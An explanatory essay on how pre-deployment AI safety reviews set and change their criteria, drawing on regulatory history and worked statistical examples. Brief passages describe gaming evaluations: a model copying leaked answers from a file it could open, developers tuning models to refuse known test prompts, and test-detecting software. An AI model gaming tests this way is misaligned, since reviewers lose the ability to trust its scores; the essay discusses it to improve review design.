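# Shifting criteria and reviewer turnover in pre-deployment AI safety reviews

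## What a pre-deployment safety review decides and what can change during it

A pre-deployment safety review assesses whether an AI model's dangers and safeguards permit its release, and on what conditions. The developer carries it out, sometimes with a government body or an outside evaluator. Its terms can change very late. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had planned to open its new GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June 2026. The US government asked it to start smaller, and OpenAI launched a limited preview for a few partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. On 8 July, the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events.

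A criterion is anything the verdict depends on: the harm to avoid, the threshold, the test, the pass rule or the required safeguard. The June change was to the safeguard, since limiting access to known partners is a way of limiting misuse. OpenAI said it limited access because the government asked it to, and the statements the Center quotes from that day include no new finding about the models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials had learned something or had only become more cautious. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. A review needs stable criteria, or nobody can trust its verdicts, but it also needs a way to change criteria that turn out to be wrong.

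### The steps of a review

Developers describe their reviews in safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out their thresholds, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks as they stood in December 2025. METR is a nonprofit that also tests models. Together, the frameworks describe a review of about seven steps, though few developers separate the steps so cleanly, and three of the twelve frameworks set no capability thresholds.

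Reviewers first decide which version of the model to examine, which tools it will have, and when to examine it. The version matters a good deal. OpenAI found that versions of deep research, its tool for long web investigations, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats before it added mitigations. Reviewers who tested only the finished product might have missed this.

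The next component is a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to serious harm. Most frameworks cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated research that speeds up AI development. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so the two companies would review the same model for different risks.

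Capability tests then measure whether the model has the abilities assumed in the threat model. Reviewers compare the results with a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or blocks release. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it automated acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. A low score is informative only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, an effort called elicitation. METR found commitments to elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks.

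If the model crosses a threshold, reviewers test its safeguards. They check whether the filters and refusals hold against people who try to get around them, and whether the developer's security would stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Residual risk is the danger that remains after safeguards are applied, and deciding whether it is low enough is a matter of judgement rather than measurement. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic's aims for "acceptable levels", but neither phrase specifies a number. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they can accommodate different models while the understanding of risk is still developing. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely more on quantitative benchmarks.

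Someone then has to approve the deployment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions under which the developer will hold back a deployment. Approval can also come with conditions, and the main disagreement is often over this last step. The conditions might include limiting release to a preview for named partners or monitoring certain uses more closely.

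### Who reviews, and on what legal footing

Developers' own teams do most of the review work. In the United States, the main government tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was originally called the US AI Safety Institute and has also changed leaders. A summary by the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that had submitted models to CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government. Developers also contract private evaluators or give access to nonprofits such as METR. All these outside testers need the developer's consent to see a model before release.

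US federal law leaves that consent to the developer. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The original proposal, according to Taft, was 90 days. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration finished the detailed testing framework in August but had still not published it in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

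Later events cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models already in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the models' guardrails. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, concluding that it had no other way to comply. Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the episode on the lack of a standard process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy, and adds that it is unsettled whether export law covers a foreigner's use of a model hosted in America.

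That was a withdrawal of released models, not a pre-deployment review. But OpenAI's restricted preview followed two weeks later, and the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group hostile to the administration, concludes that the country now has de facto licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that a mandatory scheme would need authority from an existing statute or a new one. Both can be right, because a government may lack the legal power to demand a review and still have enough leverage that developers would rather not challenge it. OpenAI said only that cooperating was the best way towards wider access, so how much Anthropic's experience influenced it has to be inferred.

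In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which provides for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump described it as "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories have since agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline and still release several models before anyone reads an audit.

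Binding duties come from US states and from Europe. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish changes to it. The framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer decides where to set them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. Ziosi also reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

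The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but does not make them wait for a regulator's approval. The accompanying Code of Practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance. Its signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Once a model reaches the top tier, the developer therefore has to define another.

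Congress has passed no equivalent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three pending bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test | What would happen before release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The developer would need approval to release an advanced model |
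| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but would set no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release |

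The SAFE AI Act has the broadest scope because its evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Other proposals would not change the review itself. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers keep the technical means to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September on a bill that would ban superintelligence outright, so there would be no such systems to review.

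### What can move

A review's verdict rests on five layers, and a change in any of them can reverse it. The bottom layer is the harm being reviewed. Cohere's framework includes discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, which most other developers' frameworks leave out, so a model could fail a review at Cohere for harms that those developers would never review.

Small changes in a threshold's wording can change whether a model crosses it. OpenAI sets its "High" biological threshold at meaningful help to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021. Suppose OpenAI replaced that baseline with the tools available today, including other companies' chatbots. The same model, with the same test scores, would add less to what a novice could already do and might fall below the threshold. But keeping the 2021 baseline can lead a company to restrict help that anyone can get elsewhere.

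The test is the set of tasks and the tools, time and number of attempts allowed for them. A pass rule, such as "at most 10 of 50 tasks solved", turns the results into a verdict. The safeguard is the protection that a model over the limit must have before it can be released.

The people in a review can change too. The tester runs the evaluations, the judge weighs the results against the criteria, and the decision-maker approves or refuses release. One person may hold two of these roles, and a law can move a role between institutions, as the MONITOR Act would by shifting the final decision from a company's leadership to a federal regulator. A new judge can change the outcome even if all five layers stay the same on paper, because two careful people may disagree about what "sufficiently minimize" requires.

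### The two errors

A review can go wrong by releasing a dangerous model, which harms the victims of an attack, or by blocking a safe one, which hurts users and the developer. Users and developers can be quick to object to a block. A customer of Anthropic sued eleven days after the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though nobody has shown that the restriction was a mistake.

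An invented example shows how the layers of a review affect the tradeoff between passing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one. Reviewers worry that a model will let an unskilled person break into company networks. They give it 50 hacking tasks and pass it if it solves at most 10. Suppose a dangerous model solves each task with probability 0.3, a safe one with probability 0.15, and success on one task does not affect the next. The number solved then follows a binomial distribution, so the dangerous model passes about 8% of the time and the rule blocks the safe one about 12% of the time.

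If reviewers move the pass limit to 13 tasks, they will block the safe model in about 1% of reviews but pass the dangerous one in about 33%. No limit brings both errors to zero. A longer test with a proportionally higher limit would reduce both, at least if the tasks are independent, which real tasks rarely are.

Changing the test can have the same effect even if the pass rule does not change. If the testers allow fewer attempts at each task, the solve rates might drop to 0.2 for the dangerous model and 0.1 for the safe one. With the limit still at 10, the dangerous model would then pass 58% of the time, and someone who read only the pass rule would not notice that anything was different.

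Changing the harm or the threshold, by contrast, changes what counts as an error. Suppose the reviewers narrow the harm from break-ins at any company to break-ins at hospitals and power stations, or raise the threshold from helping a novice to helping a professional. A model that lets novices break into small firms' networks would then be reclassified from dangerous to safe. The review's records would no longer count its release as a mistake, even though small firms would still suffer the break-ins. Widening the harm or lowering the threshold has the opposite effect, keeping models unreleased that the old wording would have cleared.

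The safeguard matters once a model has failed the test. Suppose the developer may still release the model if a filter stops 95 of 100 trial attacks, and the filter stops 93. If the requirement is lowered to 90, the model is released and more real attacks are likely to succeed. Raising it to 99 would also hold back models whose filters were good enough. Now suppose the requirement stays at 95 but the judge is replaced. If the old judge counted a partly successful attack as stopped and the new one does not, the filter's score falls even though the filter, the attacks and the written rule are the same.

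## Why criteria should hold still and why they sometimes must move

A developer that knows the limit will stay at 10 tasks out of 50 can plan for it. It can test an early version of the model, see that it solves 14, and spend the remaining months on safeguards or further training. If the limit might be 7 or 13 by the time of the review, the developer cannot tell how much of that work will be enough.

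Stable criteria also protect the reviewer. Executives, customers and sometimes officials will press for the release of an expensive model, and a reviewer can resist them more easily by pointing to a rule than by defending a personal judgement. Stability is also fairer to developers, since two models that each solve 12 tasks should get the same verdict even if they are reviewed a month apart. If the limit keeps moving, a rising pass rate might reflect safer models or only an easier review.

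Government regulators have similar reasons to leave rules alone. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, point out that an agency has trouble making a company comply with a rule it may soon soften, and that an agency that reverses itself can look weak or open to political pressure. They also speculate that companies would often rather have a poor rule than a changing one, because a change can ruin a business plan.

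### What published criteria are worth

The economist Ariel Stern measured some of the delay caused by unclear criteria in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), a study of how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes to approve high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers. Stern's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014), gives the details. The data cover 847 approved devices whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes, and Stern compared the first device approved in each code with the next one whose maker applied after that approval. After adjustment for the firm, the medical specialty, the year and several other factors, the first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review.

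Stern used heart and circulation devices to test whether reviewers simply need time to understand a new technology. The test was possible because the FDA sometimes opens a new product code for a variant of something it already knows, such as a defibrillator with two electrodes in the heart instead of one. The first device in a new code still took five to seven months longer after Stern accounted for whether the underlying technology was new. Novelty had no detectable effect, but the margin of error is about 11 months either way, so novelty may matter more than the result suggests.

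Stern then examined what happened after the FDA published its criteria. Makers of drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medication, began applying in 2002. The FDA did not issue formal guidance on how it would judge these stents until 2008, after it had approved four. Stern studied this document and three others, which together covered nine product codes. Average approval times fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months after publication. When Stern matched the devices with similar ones that had no guidance, the estimated fall was 6.1 months, or 41%.

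That estimate rests on 64 applications, only 15 of which came after the guidance. Recent applications also appear in the data only if the FDA has already approved them, which makes recent reviews look quicker than they are. For this reason, Stern excluded applications after 2007 from the main comparison, but the guidance documents date from 2008 to 2010. Matching devices by year of application should remove part of the bias. Stern did not examine whether the faster approvals were as safe.

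The finding supports clear criteria more directly than it supports fixed ones. The FDA published its guidance partway through each product's history, so applicants gained from a change that made the requirements explicit. An AI developer might benefit similarly if reviewers spelled out what a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" requires, even though doing so would change the criterion.

### Why a promised rule is tempting to break

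Publishing a rule does not ensure that the reviewer will apply it. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants no houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not build flood defences there. If people build there anyway, defending their houses becomes worth the cost, so people who foresee this ignore the announcement.

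An AI review can fail in the same way. Suppose releasing a model is worth 4 units to the public, but without safeguards it will also do 3 units of expected harm. Safeguards would remove the harm and cost the developer 3 units, while release would earn the developer 10. The reviewer announces that it will not allow the release of any model without safeguards. A developer that believes this adds the safeguards, spending 3 units to earn 10, and the public gains 4.

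Suppose the developer skips the safeguards and there is no time to add them. Blocking the model gives the public nothing, whereas releasing it gives 4 minus 3, or 1. A reviewer who cares only about the public will therefore break the promise and release it. A developer that expects this won't build the safeguards, and the public ends up with 1 instead of 4.

Nobody in the example is dishonest, and real reviewers face more temptation than the reviewer there, because most of them work for the developer, which stands to lose the 10. But a reviewer who expects to judge many more models has a reason to hold firm, because after one exception every later developer will know that the reviewer may break the promise.

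Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for example by having new ones take effect only after two years. Aviation regulators similarly fix the safety rules for a new aircraft type when its maker applies. If a change cannot affect the model now under review, nobody has a reason to demand it to influence that review.

### When the criterion itself is wrong

A rule that reviewers never change will also keep its original mistakes. People usually write a safety threshold before they know much about the danger, and they may choose the wrong thing to measure. American limits on airborne particles began with black smoke, as McCray and colleagues recount, and covered all suspended particles together. Later studies tied illness most strongly to the smaller ones, so a city could have met the limit and still had dangerous air. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore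 switched to particles under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5.

A rule made in ignorance can also be too strict. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared established types of medical device that the FDA had deregulated with types it had not. Deregulation brought more and better new technologies, more companies entered the market, and the prices of medical procedures fell. Severe adverse events did not increase, and for mature technologies they declined. Rogers thinks product standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review before sale. This is good evidence for loosening rules on products with a long record of use, which a new AI model does not have.

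A test can become unreliable even when its threshold is sound. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The legal limit still made sense, but a laboratory result no longer showed whether a car met it.

An AI developer can weaken a test without cheating. Questions similar to the test's may end up in the training data, or engineers may adjust a model until it refuses the dangerous requests they know reviewers will try. The model's score then improves more than its safety does. If reviewers keep the same test and limit, they will apply a lower standard than the one they set.

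If a review's criteria cover only biological weapons and cyberattacks, reviewers cannot fail a model for being very good at talking people out of their savings. Drug regulators have long faced this problem, because clinical trials follow a fairly small and healthy group, and some side effects appear only when a wider range of patients takes the drug. McCray and colleagues describe the calls for reform that followed reports of serious side effects from the painkiller Vioxx, which was already on sale.

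### Changing rules on a schedule

McCray and colleagues asked whether governments could correct old rules without waiting for a disaster. They use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which an agency commits in advance to reconsidering a rule from scratch, and someone makes a systematic effort to have new evidence ready when it does.

The researchers found 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules, but only five qualified as such programmes. More than half failed the first check, which required that the initiative had really happened and had changed something substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that the agencies had kept any of them. Some other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence. The highway safety agency produced a series of studies of how its rules had worked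 but, as far as its own staff knew, never used the studies to revise anything.

The best developed of the five is the EPA's programme for air quality standards. Congress requires a fresh review of each standard every five years:

1. EPA research staff summarise everything known about a pollutant's effects on health.
2. A committee of outside scientists checks that summary.
3. Policy officials decide whether to recommend a new standard to the head of the agency.

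In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are therefore somewhat separate from those who decide what to do about it. In air safety, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not certify aircraft. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations.

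A scheduled review also gives people a reason to look for evidence, since few will pay for research on a question that the government treats as closed. Before its reviews of the particle standard, the EPA had a ten-year research programme aimed at the main gaps in knowledge.

The EPA missed its five-year deadlines, and some reviews began only after opponents sued. Still, it completed reviews for six pollutants, which led it to tighten some standards and relax others. McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking officials and lawyers for suggestions, and they did not compare the results with those of fixed rules. Their survey shows that planned adaptation is feasible, but not that it produces better rules.

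For AI reviews, the main advantage of setting revision dates in advance is that reviewers choose them before they know which model a revision will help, which separates a change of criteria from any one verdict. But five years is far too long for a field in which developers release several models a year, and even an annual review of the criteria might come too late. The air safety programme suggests an alternative, because it investigates when something goes wrong rather than on a fixed date.

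Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener's *Adaptive Regulation* (2019) distinguishes schemes in which officials decide each adjustment to a rule from schemes in which the rule adjusts automatically as data arrive. An automatic formula leaves little room for favouritism, but somebody has to know beforehand which data will matter. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* suggests that agencies can sometimes design a rule so that they can test whether it works and easily readjust it, but warns that changing a rule has drawbacks as well as benefits. Nuclear regulation reflects this concern, since the American regulator generally has to justify new requirements for plants it has already licensed.

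A developer that knows stricter criteria will take effect in January has a reason to submit its model in December, perhaps before finishing the safety work.

### How standards move without a decision

Rules about changing criteria only help if people notice that they are changing them. *Constructed Criteria* (Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, 2005) showed how easily people can fail to notice. In one of its hiring experiments, participants considered applicants for police chief. Some applicants had street experience and others had more formal education, and the researchers varied which background the man had. Participants rated education as more important when the man had it than when he lacked it. They saw the applicants' qualifications accurately but changed their view of what the job required.

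The bias disappeared when participants committed to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex. The experiments were on gender stereotypes, so applying their results to AI reviews is an inference. The same process could occur wherever reviewers favour an outcome and the criterion is loosely worded. A team that wants to release a model might decide that the test the model passed is the important one.

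Standards can also shift when nobody favours an outcome. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants. Those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. It made no difference whether the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for being consistent.

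The effect also appeared in a task closer to a safety review, in which participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In a press release on Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert said that institutions may need mechanisms to guard against the effect, but that nobody yet knew what would prevent it.

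The most relevant experiment for AI reviews may be the reversed one, in which the researchers made blue dots more common and participants became less willing to call a dot blue. If models keep getting more capable, reviewers will see alarming results more often, and a transcript that would have worried them two years earlier may start to look ordinary. However, the reversed experiment used only coloured dots, and participants in all these studies had no written definitions or past cases to consult. A count of solved tasks should be less prone to this shift than a judgement about whether an attack "partly" succeeded.

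The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower and deadlier shift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber rings that sealed their joints against hot gas, and the design allowed for no damage to them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They analysed the damage and concluded that a margin of safety remained. Rings eroded on more flights, and the engineers gradually came to treat erosion as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986 a joint failed, and all seven people aboard Challenger died.

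Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures, and each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. Nobody proposed a policy of flying the shuttle with damaged seals.

The safe flights were only weak evidence. Challenger's last mission was the 25th of the shuttle programme. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 38%. An AI developer that has released a few models with leaky safeguards and seen no catastrophe has learned even less, particularly if each new model is more capable than the last.

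### Telling a correction from a moved goalpost

Moving the goalposts means changing a criterion because of the result it would give, without new evidence about the harm or the test. Reviewers can check a proposed change by asking five questions:

1. Did the people proposing the change already know the result?
2. Is there new evidence about the harm or the test?
3. Would they make the same change if it pushed the verdict the other way?
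4. Will it apply to every model, including those they have already judged?
5. Did they record the old criterion, the new one and the reason?

Reviewers may still have good reason to change a criterion after they know the result, because many flaws in a test are found only when someone examines the results. But the evidence for the change then matters more, and so does whether they would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way. Nobody can check these points later without a written record, though a record cannot justify a bad change.

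The first example is a proposal to tighten a limit. A model solves 8 of the 50 hacking tasks, which is under the limit of 10, so it passes. A senior reviewer who already knows the result reads the transcripts, finds them unsettling and proposes a limit of 7. The transcripts would count as new evidence if they showed, say, that the model had been one step from solving another ten tasks, but the reviewer points to nothing like that. Nobody would have suggested the change if the model had solved 3 tasks, and nobody plans to re-examine earlier models that solved 8. The reviewer is moving the goalposts, even though the motive is caution.

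A delayed release is easier to undo than a catastrophe, which is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for tightening a criterion than for loosening it. Tightening still requires some evidence, and an uneasy reviewer can look for it before the verdict or propose a lower limit for later reviews.

In another case, the change loosens the criterion. A model solves 12 tasks and fails. Its developer finds from the logs that four of the test's tasks had their answers in a file the model could open, and that the model copied all four. The reviewers propose to drop those tasks and keep the limit at a fifth of the total, which is 9 of the remaining 46. Under that rule, the model has 8 and passes.

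The result was known here too, but the evidence is new and concerns the test. The reversed case is harder because the developer looked for flaws only after its model had failed. Reviewers who inspect tasks only when a developer complains will find only the errors that hurt developers, so they should also check the other 46 tasks, including for faults that made a task impossible to solve.

Applying the change to every model may be uncomfortable. Suppose the reviewers cleared a different model in the spring after it solved 10 tasks, none of them among the four with leaked answers. Under the corrected rule, that model has solved 10 of 46, which is over the limit. The reviewers are correcting the test only if they will reopen that verdict too. If they apply the new count only to the model whose developer complained, they are changing the standard for one model, even though the flaw was real.

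## Writing the criteria down before testing starts

Reviewers can tell a correction from an unjustified change only if they have a record of the old criterion that is detailed enough to prevent later disputes about what it was. Aviation regulators have recorded their criteria this way for decades. Their rules show what a reviewer can hold fixed while a complicated product is still being developed, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when old criteria carry over to a new design.

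### What aircraft regulators freeze

A manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a new type of aircraft. Section 21.17 of the federal aviation rules (*Designation of applicable regulations*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations) generally ties the design to the requirements in force on the day the manufacturer applied. Those requirements stay fixed for five years for airliners and other transport aircraft, and three years for other types, unless the manufacturer shows when it applies why it needs longer.

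If the time runs out, the manufacturer can apply again under the current rules or ask for an extension. With an extension, it chooses a new date and must meet the rules in force on that date, which for an airliner can't be more than five years before the FAA issues the certificate. If a company applied in January 2020 and got its certificate in January 2027, its airliner would have to meet the rules as they stood in January 2022 or later.

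A manufacturer may also choose to adopt a newer rule, but it must then accept any other amendment the FAA finds directly related. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that asked for a newer version of a hacking test would have to accept the pass limit that came with it.

Section 21.16 lets the FAA write special conditions for design features that the frozen rules don't cover. In the 2014 print edition, where this section comes just before the CFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2014), the FAA must aim for a level of safety "equivalent to that established in the regulations". The agency can therefore add a requirement partway through, but not to raise the overall standard. AI reviewers could adopt the same limit. If they found that a new model could coordinate a hundred copies of itself, they could add a test of what the copies do together, but they couldn't use the discovery to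 tighten an unrelated biology test.

Regulators write special conditions before anyone has much experience with the new feature, so the conditions can be wrong. The FAA wrote some in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. In January 2013 it grounded the U.S. 787 fleet after one battery caught fire and another overheated.

### Inherited criteria and the 737 MAX

Manufacturers often modify an approved design instead of starting again. Under section 21.101 of the eCFR, *Designation of applicable regulations*, the modified design must by default meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. But the manufacturer may use older rules for parts the change does not affect, for changes the FAA does not consider significant, and where a newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. A change automatically counts as significant if the assumptions behind the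 original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier modifications, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to redesign an aircraft through a series of small steps.

The FAA first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as a modification of it. The MAX had to meet many newer rules, but the FAA let Boeing follow older ones in several areas, including cockpit alerts, where Boeing had argued that fully complying with the newer rule would be impractical.

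The MAX's larger engines changed the way the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise such a fault and correct it. American accident investigators later found that Boeing had not examined how pilots would respond when the same fault also set off several alarms.

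An international panel convened by the FAA criticised the practice of judging each change separately and recommended that regulators assess how each one affects the whole aircraft. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so inherited rules were not the only problem. It is uncertain whether newer cockpit alerts would have saved either flight.

AI developers also release modified versions of models they have already reviewed, and repeating every test would be wasteful. But an old result may depend on an assumption that is no longer true. For example, a model that failed at hacking without internet access may do much better once it can look things up. Reviewers who reuse a result should therefore write down what it assumes, and somebody has to check that the assumption still holds for the new version.

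### Thresholds that two reviewers could read differently

An AI developer's safety framework serves some of the same purposes as the FAA's rules, but its central terms are much less precise. The table compares how three developers describe the level at which a model gives dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons. The wording comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

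| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" them | "Meaningful" assistance beyond what 2021 tools offered | Uplift, meaning an increase in what they can do |
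| The harm | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm at a severe scale |

The developers also describe different people. A lone microbiologist with $2,000 has few resources but is not a novice, while a group with $1 million and no scientists might count as a novice for OpenAI and as well resourced for Google DeepMind. Reviewers could also disagree about what "significantly" means. One might say a model helps significantly if it halves the time a student needs to write a plan. Another might ask whether the plan would have failed without the model, and reach the opposite conclusion from the same transcripts.

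Anthropic narrows some of its terms in footnotes. Its threshold for new kinds of weapon concerns a model that can replace one of a small number of leading specialists, and Anthropic suggests in the footnotes that "a small number" could mean hundreds. The baseline for this threshold is a world in which people have only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for familiar weapons has no such baseline, so reviewers have to supply their own.

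The same policy has a more numerical threshold for AI that automates research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice its usual rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of such progress in one year would bring an 81-fold gain. Reviewers who agree that the gain was 81-fold must still judge whether it is "plausible" that much of the speed-up came from automation rather than from more staff or computers.

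Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to ask for a strong argument that the model is safe, and admits that developers may differ widely about what makes such an argument good. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it leaves the detail to whoever conducts each review. Reviewers should therefore write down their interpretation before testing. They should also record which version of the framework they used, because it changes often, and version 3.4 was Anthropic's fifth of 2026.

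### An attempt at measurable criteria

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tried to replace such phrases with things people can count. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* examines help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For the biological part, the team defined a novice as someone who had passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but had not completed a degree in the field. For most of the study, they defined the harm as 100 or more casualties.

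In the study, 527 participants wrote plans for imaginary attacks. Some had only ordinary internet access, some used an unreleased AI model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

The pass rule was unusually specific. The model's help counted as material only if at least one of the experts' measures, such as accuracy, showed a statistically significant rise of a tenth of its scale or more. This had to hold for both new and revised plans. The help counted as material only in the radiological results. The developer then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the modified model stayed within the limits in a retest.

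The team still had to use judgement in setting the limits. One criterion was whether the plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues based the limit for each type of weapon on the share of known plots in which attackers had gone on to use one: 55% for chemical plots (214 of 387), 26% for biological plots (23 of 89) and 7% for radiological plots (3 of 42). The experts thought the radiological plans had a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, which exceeded the radiological limit but would have fallen short of the other two. They gave the chemical plans an 11% chance, which was well under the chemical limit but would have exceeded the radiological one. The limit is therefore lowest for the weapons that plotters have most rarely managed to use. The team published the numbers, so readers can object to that choice.

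Another limit turned out to be too low to distinguish between the four kinds of weapon. A model reached it if at least 10% of the responses that experts sampled were as good as an expert teacher's, and this model scored from 19% to 69% across the four. The team expects to recalibrate its limits as models improve.

Written criteria also need consistent labels and limits. The paper labels the reliability criterion C6 in its list of definitions and in one appendix, but C3 in its methods and results, and a note under the main results gives C3 a limit of 70% that belongs to another criterion. Such errors are a nuisance in a research paper, but in a release decision they could lead two reviewers to apply different rules while citing the same document.

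### How much detail the test and safeguard need

Reviewers can usually describe a harm in a sentence or two, but they need to specify a test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For instance, "fifty hacking tasks" leaves out the number of attempts, which affects the score. A model that succeeds on 15% of single attempts will solve about 56% of tasks if it gets five independent attempts at each. The description should also record the model version, the tools, the time limit and the elicitation effort.

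The number of trials in a pass rule matters as much as the percentage. Suppose a filter must stop 95% of trial attacks, and its true rate is only 93%. If testers run 100 independent attacks, the filter will pass about 29% of the time by luck. With 1,000 attacks, it will pass less than 1% of the time. Reviewers should set the number before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer whose filter fails can ask for another hundred attacks and hope for a better result.

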